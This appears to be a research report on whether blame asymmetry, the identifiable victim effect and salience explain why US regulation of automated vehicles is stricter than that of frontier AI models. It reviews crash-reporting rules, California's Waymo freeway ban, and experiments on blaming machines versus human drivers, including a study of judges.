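# Identifiable victims, blame for machines, and the strictness of automated vehicle regulation

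## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Automated vehicles use software to do all the driving, at least in some conditions, with no human expected to take over. Companies run them as driverless taxis, or robotaxis, in several American cities. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, the kind behind the leading chatbots. Governments in the United States treat the two technologies very differently. A state can take a robotaxi off the road after one crash, or even if there hasn't been a crash. The developer of a frontier model faces few binding limits, even though some experts think such models could cause or enable mass death or comparable harm (a frontier catastrophe).

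In November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three Waymo cars had driven into a construction closure on Highway 101, and another incident involved highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo replied that the cars at the construction site had hit nothing and hurt nobody. That month, no American law required developers to get a permit before releasing a frontier AI model.

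The psychological explanation of this difference is that voters, and the officials who answer to them, respond to features of robotaxi crashes that have little to do with the size of the risk. It combines three factors. Blame asymmetry is the tendency to judge the same harm more harshly when a machine caused it than when a human did. The identifiable victim effect is the claimed tendency to do more for one particular victim than for unidentified or statistical victims. Salience is how readily an event comes to mind, which depends partly on how much and how vividly the media report it. Algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs as well as a human or better, is often discussed alongside these factors but is separate, because someone can refuse to ride in a robotaxi and still blame it no more than they would blame a human driver.

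### Identified and statistical lives

The distinction behind the identifiable victim effect goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling's 1968 essay "The Life You Save May Be Your Own". Schelling expected that if a six-year-old girl needed thousands of dollars for an operation to keep her alive until Christmas, strangers would swamp the post office with small change for her. But if people learned that, without a sales tax, Massachusetts hospitals would decline and slightly more patients would die preventable deaths, he thought hardly anyone would weep or send money. Those extra patients are statistical victims, meaning people who will be harmed at some rate or probability but whom nobody can yet identify.

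Schelling's essay also introduced the term "value of statistical life", as Banzhaf (2014) recounts in *Retrospectives*. Suppose each of *N* people would pay an amount *w* to lower their own chance of death by *p*. Together they pay *Nw* and prevent *Np* expected deaths, so they value each expected death prevented at *w*/*p*. If 100,000 people pay $50 each to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000, the group spends $5 million and expects one death fewer. Nobody learns whose death was prevented. Schelling hoped that pricing small risks would avoid the moral trouble of pricing lives, but in Banzhaf's view it made the trouble worse. The calculation does not cover the girl, who is close to certain to die and whose identity everybody knows.

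Donors in Schelling's example can still save the girl, but a regulator who suspends a robotaxi permit after a crash can't help the person already injured. The suspension protects only statistical victims, the unknown people whom the same cars might have injured later. The psychological explanation therefore needs an extra assumption, that sympathy for one known victim turns into support for rules that benefit strangers.

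Ordinary road deaths show how public attention to a risk can fade. In 1899, an electric taxi in New York killed Henry Bliss, the first person to be killed by a motor vehicle in the United States, and the *New York Times* described his injuries in blunt detail. Over the following century, individual deaths stopped being news as the public got used to the risk, according to *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars* in Issues in Science and Technology, even though crashes killed an average of more than 50,000 Americans a year in the 1970s. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) gives an estimated toll of 39,345 for 2024.

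### How strict the American rules are

The claim assumes that automated vehicles are strictly regulated. Strictness here means the permits, reporting, and proof of safety a regulator requires before and during operation, and its power to suspend operation. American regulation is uneven because the federal government requires fairly little in advance and some states require a lot.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issues performance standards, and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet them. Autonomy Global's *Driving Autonomy, Defending Stability* presents this arrangement as an American advantage. The standards cover parts such as brake hoses, mirrors, seat belts and airbags, but none of them requires a test of whether software can drive. The Congressional Research Service found that NHTSA has finished only one rule on automated vehicles since it began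 work on the subject in 2018, and that rule concerns how well a vehicle protects its occupants in a crash. A company that installs its software in an ordinary car with a steering wheel and pedals can therefore satisfy every federal standard without showing NHTSA that the software drives well. NHTSA invites companies to publish voluntary safety self-assessments, and 35 have done so since 2017.

Leaving out the steering wheel is harder, because many standards were written for vehicles with a human driver. The manufacturer needs an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. According to the law firm Baker Donelson, on July 30, 2026 the robotaxi company Zoox obtained the first exemption for a passenger vehicle with no manual controls, after NHTSA found that the design would be as safe overall as a compliant vehicle.

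Federal oversight becomes more demanding once a vehicle is on the road. NHTSA can investigate suspected defects, which usually takes 4 to 18 months, and can require a recall. Since 2021 it has also required named companies to report crashes. Under NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a company must report a crash if the automated driving system was on within the previous 30 seconds and the crash killed someone, sent someone to a hospital, struck a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, set off an air bag, required a tow, or did enough property damage. For driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and control speed while a human must stay attentive, a tow or property damage alone does not trigger a report. NHTSA justifies the stricter rule for automated driving systems by their higher level of automation. In 2025 it relaxed the order somewhat. Companies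 must now report the most severe crashes within five days and lesser ones monthly, and property damage below a new threshold no longer triggers a report.

The reporting system also affects salience. Automated vehicles record and transmit detailed data, so their operators learn of crashes quickly, whereas the maker of a driver-assistance system may not hear of a crash unless the owner calls. NHTSA does not collect the number of vehicles or the miles they travel, so a journalist who looks up a robotaxi company will find a well-documented list of crashes but cannot calculate a crash rate from these data.

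Federal policy is moving in two directions. In September 2026 the US Department of Transportation promised, in *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, both to cut red tape and to write "the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency". The strategy is not binding, as Fischer (2026) explains in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*, and the competency standard has not yet been formally proposed. In Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act would set federal standards, override state laws and permit vehicles without steering wheels, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). It cleared a House panel in February 2026 by 12 votes to 11, and Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that its Democratic co-sponsor, Debbie Dingell, withdrew her sponsorship and voted no. A House committee approved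 a broader vehicle safety bill in May. By mid-July Congress had passed no law that explicitly addressed safety standards for automated vehicles, and in October Aued (2026), in *Tuesday's Headlines Do the Robot*, still described cities and states as "filling the void".

Forty-three states had enacted some legislation on automated vehicles by June 2026, with widely varying demands. California's are among the more elaborate. A manufacturer must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to deploy. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). California adopted the heavy-vehicle category on April 28, 2026, opening its roads to driverless trucks in the same package that increased its supervision of robotaxis. Since July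 1, a police officer who sees an apparent traffic violation can issue a notice of noncompliance, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond (Covington, 2026). The DMV can also change a permit, and it imposed the November freeway ban by adding a restriction to Waymo's deployment permit (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

Washington, D.C. is stricter still. Companies may only test automated vehicles there, and only with an operator inside (Fischer and Reinstein, 2026, *Hearing on D.C. Autonomous Vehicle Bill Highlights Benefits and Concerns*). A bill to allow driverless taxis failed in a council committee on November 12, 2026 (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*).

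The psychological explanation therefore has to account for the permits that some states require, the federal reporting duty, and how quickly California suspends permits, rather than for strict regulation in general. It also has to fit the fact that the federal government has loosened its design and reporting rules while robotaxi mishaps were in the news. The Zoox exemption would be hard to explain if public reaction to crashes were the only influence on regulation.

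### From a crash to a rule

The psychological explanation is a causal chain with four steps: a crash occurs, people react to it, their reaction becomes political demand, and a regulator acts. Blame asymmetry and the identifiable victim effect mainly influence the second step, by changing how strongly people react to a crash they have heard about. Salience determines how many people hear about the crash and whether they still remember it when an official has to make a decision.

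Some events of 2026 look like the end of this chain. In July Kevin Mullin, a congressman from San Mateo, introduced a federal bill on how automated vehicles must deal with emergency crews. Maxwell (2026) reports in *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies* that the bill followed incidents in which Waymo cars had delayed responders, worsened traffic jams and driven through construction zones. The same month, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) described the administration's planned rules on driving behavior as an attempt to address mishaps. This sequence doesn't show what caused the proposals, because a legislator who had calmly weighed the real danger of a fire engine stuck behind a stopped car might have written the same bill.

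Regulators can also act without the middle steps. A California police officer can issue a notice of noncompliance, which the company must answer, even if the public hasn't heard of the violation. In Washington the restriction came before any driverless service, so no local robotaxi crash can have prompted it, although crashes elsewhere may have influenced the council.

### Five predictions

If the psychological explanation is right, the following should hold.

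1. People judge identical crashes worse when a machine drove. Experimenters can test this by giving two groups the same account of a crash, changing only the driver, and comparing how much blame each group assigns. Equal ratings, or harsher ones for the human, would knock out blame asymmetry.

2. Identified victims raise support for rules as well as donations. A study in which people give more to a named child than to a statistic leaves this open, because the gift helps the child and a regulation arrives too late for the victim who prompted it. The right comparison is between people who read about a named victim and people who read equivalent statistics, with support for a rule as the outcome.

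3. Regulatory action follows victims and news coverage more closely than it follows risk. Only real cases can test this. A suspension after an incident that hurt nobody would count against the role of victims, though salience could still explain it if the coverage was heavy. The difficulty is to measure the risk. The Congressional Research Service cites industry reviews of roughly 7 million miles in which automated vehicles had 85% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers and 57% fewer police-reported ones. It adds that the vehicles run only in limited areas, and that a software update can make past mileage a poor guide to the current system.

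4. Within AI policy, harms with named victims get binding rules before harms without them. This comparison removes some of the differences between cars and software, since the same companies and often the same models are involved in both kinds of harm. Binding rules on frontier catastrophe that arrived first, or at the same time, would count against the explanation.

5. People worry little about catastrophes that have no victims yet. Opinion surveys bear on this directly. If most people turn out to worry a good deal about frontier catastrophe and strict rules still do not follow, then the obstacle lies somewhere between public opinion and the law, and a theory about how people respond to victims does not explain it.

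### Rival explanations

Several other explanations could produce the same contrast, and more than one may be true.

- Legal authority: states already license drivers and enforce traffic law, so a motor vehicle department has a permit it can withdraw, while no agency holds an equivalent permit for frontier models.
- Better evidence of harm: a crash leaves wreckage, sensor data and a mandatory report, whereas a frontier catastrophe has not happened and experts disagree about its probability, so a regulator free of any bias might still act on crashes sooner.
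- Industry influence: frontier developers may be better at keeping binding rules away than robotaxi companies, which face organized opponents of their own, including the unions that resisted the SELF DRIVE Act and the critics who raised job losses in Washington, as reported by Collins (2026), in *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*.
- Good reasons for judging machines more strictly: the essay in Issues in Science and Technology argues that citizens may fairly expect more of complex, centralized systems they have to trust, and points out that nobody shrugs off a plane crash on the grounds that planes are safer than cars.

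## Experiments on blame for identical crashes

The standard test of blame asymmetry uses a short written story about a crash, with two versions that differ only in whether the driver is a human or a machine. Researchers randomly assign participants to a version, then ask how much the driver is to blame, often on a scale from 0 to 100. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a reliable gap between their ratings comes from the change of driver. Participants who see only one version don't know that the researchers are comparing humans with machines, so they can't adjust their answers to look fair.

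Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues used stories of this kind in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* (2023). In one, a car is moving slowly between parked cars when a child runs out. The car swerves, misses the child and hits a parked car, and its passenger suffers minor injuries. Half the participants read that an experienced driver with "an impeccable safety record" was at the wheel, and the other half read that an advanced computer system with the same record was driving.

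Two measures of effect size appear often in this research. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the individual ratings. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Eta squared (η²) is roughly the share of the variation in ratings associated with one factor. If η² is 0.04 for the type of driver, about 96% of the variation comes from other sources, such as the details of the crash or the habits of the person rating it.

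### More blame for the machine, usually

Liu and Du (2021) named the asymmetry. Their stories described car crashes caused by either an automated system or the human supervising it. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People blame a vehicle's automated system more than its driver*, participants put more blame and responsibility on the system and its manufacturer than on a human driver who caused a crash. When the automation was at fault, they also judged the crash more severe and less acceptable, whether it injured or killed someone, and wanted more compensation for the victim. Liu suggests that a crash caused by automation arouses more anger and other negative feelings, and that anger increases blame.

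The two versions of the story weren't quite identical, though. As Zhang and colleagues point out, Liu and Du called the machine's fault a "malfunction" and the human's "inattentiveness". A malfunction suggests a defective product, while most drivers can remember being inattentive, so the wording alone could have produced part of the gap.

Zhang and colleagues used the same wording for the human and the machine. They recruited 206 British adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant read about six situations, each with three endings: a near miss, a collision without injury, and a collision with injury. In five of the six situations, participants blamed the machine more than the human (η² = 0.04), but only when the car had hit something.

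In the exception, a car drives around a stopped bus, and pedestrians step into the road from in front of the bus. Participants blamed the human driver more (η² = 0.03). The researchers suspected that people expect a human to know that passengers have just got off a stopped bus and may cross. In the other situations the danger came without warning, and people may expect a computer to react faster than a person.

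To test this, they wrote two versions of four situations and gave them to 200 participants. In the version with strong cues, a pedestrian at the curb faces the road and looks both ways before stepping out. In the version with weak cues, the pedestrian faces away and steps backward into the road. Another pair replaced two people quarreling with two people chatting, and a third replaced the bus with a truck. Participants blamed the machine more when the cues were weak and the human more when the cues were strong. The effect was small (η² = 0.02, *p* = 0.032), but the researchers had predicted it. The researchers concluded that people blame each kind of driver for failing at what they think it does well, rather than applying a single harsher standard to machines.

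Both results limit what blame asymmetry can explain. California's freeway ban of November 2026 followed an incident in which, by Waymo's account, its cars drove into a construction closure without hitting anything. A human driver should also understand a warning like a closed lane. If the public reacts as these participants did, it should have blamed Waymo's cars no more than human drivers for the same mistake, and perhaps less.

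Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) reached a different conclusion about expectations in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*. They compared simple situations with complex ones, which demand more skill, and novel ones, which a driver is unlikely to have met. An example of a novel situation is a stationary vehicle that a driver can pass only by illegally crossing the center line. Automated vehicles cope badly with novel situations, so people who judge each driver by its abilities ought to excuse the machine.

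In the first study, 198 participants each read six stories and blamed machines more than humans overall. In the second, 317 participants each read five stories and again blamed machines more, in both novel and complex situations. The result for simple situations was inconclusive. The paper's text and captions give slightly different test statistics, but both imply that the type of driver accounts for only about 2% to 3% of the variation in blame. In the second study, the situation accounts for more than a quarter, with average blame per story at about 73 out of 100 in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones. Only two of the five stories showed a significant gap between human and machine when analyzed individually.

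Participants also thought a mistake was more likely when a machine was driving (*d* = 0.24). This fits poorly with the theory that people blame machines for falling short of high expectations. Franklin and colleagues suggest instead that people may hold machines to a higher standard even while considering them worse drivers. But they asked how likely a mistake was after participants had read several stories in which the driver crashed, and they acknowledge that the stories may have influenced the answers. Zhang's participants had read that the machine had a spotless record. The two experiments therefore leave open whether high expectations cause the extra blame.

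A much larger experiment found that the gap can disappear as people learn more. In *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024) asked 2,647 English speakers from several countries to act as investigators of a crash at a busy intersection. Either a human taxi driver or a self-driving car had hit another car and injured its driver. After reading a deliberately vague description, participants blamed the self-driving car slightly more (64.0 out of 100) than the human (59.8; *d* = 0.16). They then received five pieces of evidence: whether the human or machine driver had wanted the crash, had caused it intentionally, could have foreseen it, was good at driving, and had tried to prevent it. Average blame rose to 72.9, with no significant difference between human and machine.

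Early news of a real crash often resembles the vague version, and an investigator's report resembles the full one. If the result holds for real crashes, blame asymmetry should influence officials' decisions most within days of a crash and least after an investigation. The experiment didn't test this directly, and its evidence included facts about desire and intention that investigators wouldn't normally establish about a car.

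Participants still blamed the taxi company far more when the car drove itself (68.4 points) than when its human driver crashed (34.8 points; *d* = 1.05), a much larger effect than any difference between the drivers. They gave the self-driving car's programmer 70.9 points and its manufacturer 65.7, while a human driver's former instructor received 21.1. Even the injured person got more blame when the car drove itself (26.3 against 20.9). The company result matters for regulation because states issue permits to companies. A person who blames a robotaxi no more than a taxi driver may still be much angrier at the robotaxi's operator than at an ordinary taxi firm.

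Stojilović and colleagues cite a contrary result, a 2016 study by Li and others in which people blamed self-driving cars less than human drivers for injuring pedestrians. The newest experiments mostly find more blame for machines, with qualifications. *Road rage against the machine* (2025), a study whose design the researchers registered in advance, reports that human participants blamed the machine more than the human driver in a new crash story. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, gave similar ratings, though the earlier GPT-3.5 did not. GPT-4's ratings aren't independent evidence, because it was trained on human writing, and the researchers propose that its bias may arise differently from the human one.

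Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Should AI be allowed to break the law?*, studied decisions that call for discretion, such as whether to straddle a solid line to let an ambulance pass. In three experiments, they compared how people judged humans and machines that used such discretion or declined to. Participants blamed machines more than humans for the same illegal maneuver, and trusted them less. When the maneuver was legal, the difference depended on how urgent the situation was. An automated vehicle can therefore be criticized both for blocking an ambulance and for breaking a traffic rule to let it pass.

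### Less blame when a human shares the driving

The most important contrary evidence comes from cars in which a human and a machine share control. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, ran five studies in which such a car kills a pedestrian. The primary driver operates the car, while the secondary driver monitors and can intervene. The machine is the primary driver in Tesla's Autopilot, whereas in Toyota's Guardian the human drives and the machine can override.

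The researchers wrote two kinds of story. In a "bad intervention", the primary driver is on a safe course and the secondary driver swerves into the pedestrian. Only one driver makes a mistake, and participants blamed that driver heavily, whether it was a human or a machine. In a "missed intervention", the primary driver heads for the pedestrian and the secondary driver does nothing. Both drivers make a mistake, and participants consistently blamed the human more than the machine.

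| Study | Participants in the analysis | Material | Extra blame on the human, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short stories, four two-driver cars | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short stories, human and machine sharing control | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Dilemma: hit five pedestrians or one | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Imitation newspaper articles | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000 | Imitation newspaper articles, nationally representative US sample | 2.6 |

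The ratings in the first three studies combine blame with causal responsibility. All five differences are statistically significant, but their sizes vary greatly. The last two studies used similar material, and the gap fell from 10.7 points among online volunteers to 2.6 in the sample matched to the American population. In 33 of 40 demographic groups, the average still leaned toward blaming the human. Most of the other experiments also rely on online volunteers and have no national sample to check against, so they may overstate their effects too.

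The presence of a human lowered the machine's share of the blame even when the machine's behavior didn't change. In the first study, participants gave the car or its maker 68 points when machines filled both roles, 57.2 when a human monitored the machine, and 53.4 when the machine monitored a human. In the second study, the machine got 75.6 points as the sole driver, compared with 59.5 and 48.5 when it shared control.

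Awad and colleagues concluded almost the opposite of the psychological explanation. They expected the public to *under*-react to failures of automation in shared-control cars. In the fatal Tesla crash of 2016 and the fatal Uber crash of 2018, both human and machine made mistakes, but the press focused on the human. The researchers argued that if juries set the standard for such cars, they would be too lenient with manufacturers, who would then have too little reason to improve their designs. They compared this with the years before the 1960s, when courts seldom held carmakers liable for occupants' injuries because drivers were blamed for crashes. Top-down regulation then required manufacturers to design cars that protect people in a crash, and the researchers thought automated driving might need similar regulation. They saw a risk of over-reaction only where the machine overrides a human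 who is driving correctly and kills someone.

The two sets of findings can both be true because they measure different things. The experiments on single drivers compare a machine with a human who crashed in the same way in a separate story. Awad's missed-intervention studies measure how people divide blame between a human and a machine in the same car. People can blame a machine more than a human in the first comparison and still blame it much less when a negligent human is in the same car. The second of Awad's studies shows this pattern within one experiment, where the machine's blame rating of 75.6 points fell by 16 to 27 points when a human shared control.

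Other research supports this account by showing that people blame the human who might have stepped in. *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, by Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, found that people blame a human more once they know that the human could have taken over, even if only in theory. In research described in TU Delft's *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants mainly blamed the driver of a partly automated car, although they recognized that the automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash.

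Blame moves to organizations when no human supervises the vehicle. McManus, Mesick and Rutchick found that people blamed the user of an automated vehicle less than the driver of an ordinary car, and that as humans became less involved in the harm, blame shifted to manufacturers and technology executives. *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?* reports a similar pattern among 396 participants, who put little blame on users in fully automated crashes and a lot on manufacturers and the government. They assigned the government a larger share when the crash was more severe. Officials who expect to share the blame for the next serious crash have a reason to act against a robotaxi company, regardless of what they think of machines.

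This division fits US federal crash reporting rules, which are stricter for automated driving systems such as robotaxis, which have no supervising driver to blame, than for driver assistance systems such as Autopilot, which do. However, NHTSA's stated reason for the stricter rule is the higher level of automation, which would justify it even if blame played no role.

*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies with 628 people in which a human and a machine acted independently of each other in driving, medicine and military operations. Participants blamed whichever one had broken a norm, regardless of whether it was the human or the machine. Blaming either one reduced blame for the other. This suggests that machines received less blame in Awad's studies because the human was a partner or supervisor in the same vehicle, and not simply because a human was involved.

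People sometimes blame the people on board for a crash even when the vehicle is fully automated. In *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026) surveyed 34 staff at a fire station in Himeji, Japan, about an ambulance that drives without needing the crew to touch the wheel or pedals. For a crash on an ordinary journey, 21 of the 34 held the onboard crew most responsible, and 8 chose the driving system or its manufacturer. These respondents may have been thinking of an ambulance crew's professional duties, which a robotaxi passenger doesn't have.

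### How much more a death counts

Ratings of blame don't show how much safety the public would demand in return for accepting automated vehicles. Huang, van Cranenburgh and Chorus (2020), in *Death by automation*, approached that question by having people choose between policies. In the spring of 2018 they recruited 412 people near public parking facilities in The Hague and Delft. Respondents imagined the year 2045, with half of all traffic automated, and chose among three policy packages at a time, six times over. Each package listed four consequences:

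- yearly deaths caused by conventional vehicles, from 250 to 400;
- yearly deaths caused by technical failures of automated vehicles, such as a software bug, from 50 to 200;
- yearly deaths caused by malicious acts such as hacking an automated vehicle, from 0 to 90;
- the average cut in car travel time, from nothing to 30%.

Nobody had to say how bad each kind of death was. The researchers inferred it from the choices, using a standard statistical model called a logit. The model gives each package a score:

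*V* = *βC* + (1 + *λ*ₜ)*βT* + (1 + *λ*ₘ)*βM* + *γR*

Here *C*, *T* and *M* are the yearly deaths from conventional vehicles, technical failure and misuse, and *R* is the cut in travel time. The coefficient *β* is negative, because deaths make a package less attractive, and *γ* is positive. The chance that a respondent picks a package is *e* raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all three packages. A death caused by an automated vehicle lowers the score *w* = 1 + *λ* times as much as one caused by a conventional vehicle, so its relative weight *w* is 1 if *λ* is zero and 1.5 if *λ* is 0.5.

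For respondents who started from the actual situation at the time, with 600 Dutch road deaths a year and none from automated vehicles, *λ* was 0.54 for technical failure and 1.22 for misuse. So one death from a software bug counted as much as 1.54 ordinary road deaths, and one from hacking as much as 2.22.

The weight implies a safety requirement. Suppose a fleet of human-driven vehicles causes *H* deaths a year, and an automated fleet doing the same work would cause *A*. People who give each automated death the weight *w* prefer the automated fleet when *wA* < *H*, or *A*/*H* < 1/*w*. With *w* = 1.54, the automated fleet must cause fewer than 65% as many deaths for them to prefer it. If the human-driven fleet causes 600, the automated one must cause fewer than about 390. Given the statistical uncertainty in *λ*, the required reduction could be anywhere from about 24% to 44%. If hacking caused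 every automated death, the limit would be 45% of the human-driven fleet's deaths, or about 270.

The calculation counts only deaths. Respondents also valued their time, and by the estimated coefficients, a one-percentage-point cut in car travel time made up for roughly three or four deaths a year from conventional vehicles. An automated fleet that shortened journeys could therefore win approval with a worse safety record than 1/*w* implies.

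Part of the extra weight has little to do with machines themselves. Huang and colleagues suspected a reference-level effect, in which the tenth death in a category that used to have none stands out more than the 610th in a category that used to have 600. To test this, they randomly assigned respondents to one of two experiments. One group saw the real figures, while the other saw an expert's forecast for 2045 in which automated vehicles already caused dozens of deaths and conventional ones caused fewer than before. Both groups were given the same choices.

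| Cause of death | Yearly deaths from this cause at the starting point | Weight *w* | 1/*w* | Reduction in deaths needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical failure | 0 | 1.54 | 0.65 | 35% |
| Technical failure | 80 to 170 | 1.12 | 0.89 | 11% |
| Deliberate misuse | 0 | 2.22 | 0.45 | 55% |
| Deliberate misuse | 20 to 80 | 1.71 | 0.59 | 41% |

With the higher starting points, the weight for technical failure was no longer reliably different from 1. The weight for misuse fell but stayed well above 1, perhaps because people object to malice as well as to machines.

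The evidence on *how fast* the weight declines is weaker. When the researchers modeled a gradual decline, they found no significant effect across all respondents, only after excluding the 41% of the second group who said they hadn't taken the expert's forecast into account. Excluding people based on what they say afterward weakens the protection that random assignment gives. Taken at face value, the estimates for the remaining respondents imply that the extra weight vanishes at about 100 deaths a year from technical failure and about 80 from misuse. This would resemble what happened with ordinary cars, whose victims stopped being news as their numbers grew.

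The Dutch weights look small compared with the safety record that robotaxi companies report. Industry reviews cited by the Congressional Research Service put the rate of injury-causing crashes 85% below that of human drivers. If deaths were down by even roughly as much, automated vehicles would easily meet both the 35% and 55% requirements. The extra weight could by itself turn the public against robotaxis only if people doubted those figures or if the true weight were much larger. An earlier Dutch choice experiment by Overakker, which Huang and colleagues set out to check, found weights of about 4 for software bugs and 5.5 for hacking, equivalent to required reductions of 75% and 82%. People also tend to set stricter requirements when asked directly in surveys how safe an automated vehicle must be.

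### Robotaxi riders

Most participants in these experiments were judging a technology they had never used. Awad's team collected its earliest data in 2016, and the Dutch respondents made their choices in 2018, before driverless taxis were common anywhere. People who ride in driverless taxis every week might be more forgiving, or they might judge a crash more harshly because they know what the cars can normally do.

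Research on riders has concentrated on trust. *Users' Trust Evolvement in Fully Driverless Robotaxis During First Ride* (2026) tracked how passengers' trust changed during a first trip on real roads. Hao, Huang and colleagues, in *Who moves with the robotaxi?*, analyzed more than 170,000 public comments about Apollo Go, a robotaxi service in Wuhan, and distinguished people commenting as passengers from those commenting as pedestrians or motorists. Liu's team earlier gave 300 people a ride in a partly automated car, and the Society for Risk Analysis reports that the ride increased their trust and reduced their negative feelings. If anger drives the asymmetry, as Liu suspects, riding should shrink it.

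Zhang and colleagues found that a participant's attitude to automated vehicles before the experiment had almost no correlation with how much that person later blamed one for a crash. It did predict trust in the car afterward, with correlations of around 0.6. For human drivers, the correlations between earlier and later trust were much weaker, between about 0.1 and 0.3. The researchers suspect that people think of human drivers as individuals and of automated vehicles as all alike, so that one bad machine damages the reputation of the rest. They did not test whether the damage spreads this way, but it may matter more for regulation than blame does, because a suspension usually removes a whole fleet and not just the car that crashed.

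Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability*, registered a South Korean experiment with 6,200 participants, many more than in most of these studies. Each participant watches short animations of six nighttime crashes, divides the fault between the two parties by percentage, and sets an amount for pain and suffering on top of fixed economic losses of 30 million won. The defendant is either a human driver or a fully automated vehicle. Some of the automated vehicles have a camera that could have prevented the crash, and some are better than humans at predicting and avoiding collisions. The design could separate blame for being a machine from blame for failing to use a machine's advantages, which Zhang and Franklin did not separate. The task uses legal language for 4,200 participants and everyday words for the other 2,000. The registration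 describes only the plan, because it was last updated on March 31, 2026, the day data collection ended.

### From ratings to regulation

Participants in all these experiments knew that nobody had really died. Awad and colleagues note that research comparing hypothetical with real decisions gives mixed results. But the large discrepancies mostly concern what people would do themselves, and judgments of other people's conduct may carry over better to real cases. Real crashes also reach the public with photographs, grieving relatives and commentary, which the experimenters deliberately left out.

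Franklin and colleagues argue that this makes small laboratory gaps more important. If slightly more people blame the machine than the human, journalists will probably lean the same way, and people who follow the majority view among their acquaintances will turn a small difference into a large one. This is a reasonable conjecture, but their experiments had no journalists and no contact between participants. The gap could also shrink, because reporting on a real crash adds details over the following weeks, and in Stojilović's experiment additional details removed the gap between drivers.

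The samples are also narrow. Participants in Zhang's first experiment were 73% female, while the Dutch respondents were about 60% male and unusually well educated. Several studies recruited through websites that pay people small amounts to answer questionnaires. This makes the size of the effect in the general public uncertain, but it doesn't necessarily create a false asymmetry, since both groups in each experiment come from the same pool.

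The experiments also measured blame, trust, severity and compensation rather than support for particular regulations. Participants did not say whether a state should suspend a permit, require more test miles or ban robotaxis from freeways, and a person can blame a company for a crash without wanting any new rule. The Dutch experiment came closest because its respondents chose among government policies, but the policy packages listed only deaths and travel times, not what the government would require of anyone.

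## How judges and mock jurors treat harm done by machines

Judges can order those they blame to pay, which the volunteers in most blame experiments can't do. Their training might also protect them from blame asymmetry. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) tested whether it does by giving short written cases to 967 judges, nearly all of them trial judges, from Minnesota, Texas, Ohio, New York, the US federal courts and Canada. The judges took part at conference sessions whose titles gave no hint of the subject. The researchers estimate that more than 90% of those present participated, so judges with strong views on automated vehicles had little chance to select themselves into the study.

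### The taxi and the glare

Every judge read about a taxi company, Yellow Cab, that had added self-driving cars to its ordinary fleet. One of its taxis hit a pedestrian when light flashed off a mirrored-glass building. The glare made the road seem clear to a human driver in one version and to the car's sensors in the other. The materials also stated that self-driving and human-driven cars had similar accident rates, so judges had no reason to consider the machine more dangerous. Yellow Cab was the defendant in both versions, so the defendant's wealth can't explain any difference in their judgments.

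In the study of fault, 531 judges read about a taxi that hit a jaywalking woman without braking, leaving her with a badly sprained ankle, bruises and cuts. She had glanced at her phone to check that her daughter was home from school. The judges divided responsibility between the woman and the company, assigning the company an average of 52% when the taxi drove itself and 43% when a human drove.

That nine-point difference can decide whether she gets anything. In Minnesota, Ohio and Texas, where these judges sat, a plaintiff who is more than half to blame recovers nothing, and any other plaintiff's award is reduced by their share of the fault. If she lost $10,000, she would get $5,200 from a judge who put 52% of the fault on the taxi company and nothing from a judge who put 43% on it. When the taxi drove itself, 67% of the judges put at least half the fault on the company, compared with 51%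 when a human drove.

A judge could defend this difference. Rachlinski and Wistrich point out that a human can cause a serious crash through a moment's inattention, whereas a machine's failure may be the fault of engineers who tested it badly. Judges may also have expected a machine to avoid more accidents, despite the accident rates given in the materials. The danger also came without warning, and Zhang and colleagues found that people blame machines more in such situations. Rachlinski and Wistrich doubt that their result would necessarily hold if the driver could have seen the danger coming.

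The size of the gap also depends on which human the machine is compared with. In Minnesota and Texas, the researchers gave the human driver a name meant to suggest a white man (Brad), a white woman (Bonnie) or a Black man (DeShawn).

| Driver | Judges | Average fault put on the taxi | Judges who put at least half the fault on the taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | 161 | 52% | 67% |
| Bonnie | 86 | 47% | 60% |
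| DeShawn | 98 | 43% | 49% |
| Brad | 88 | 39% | 43% |

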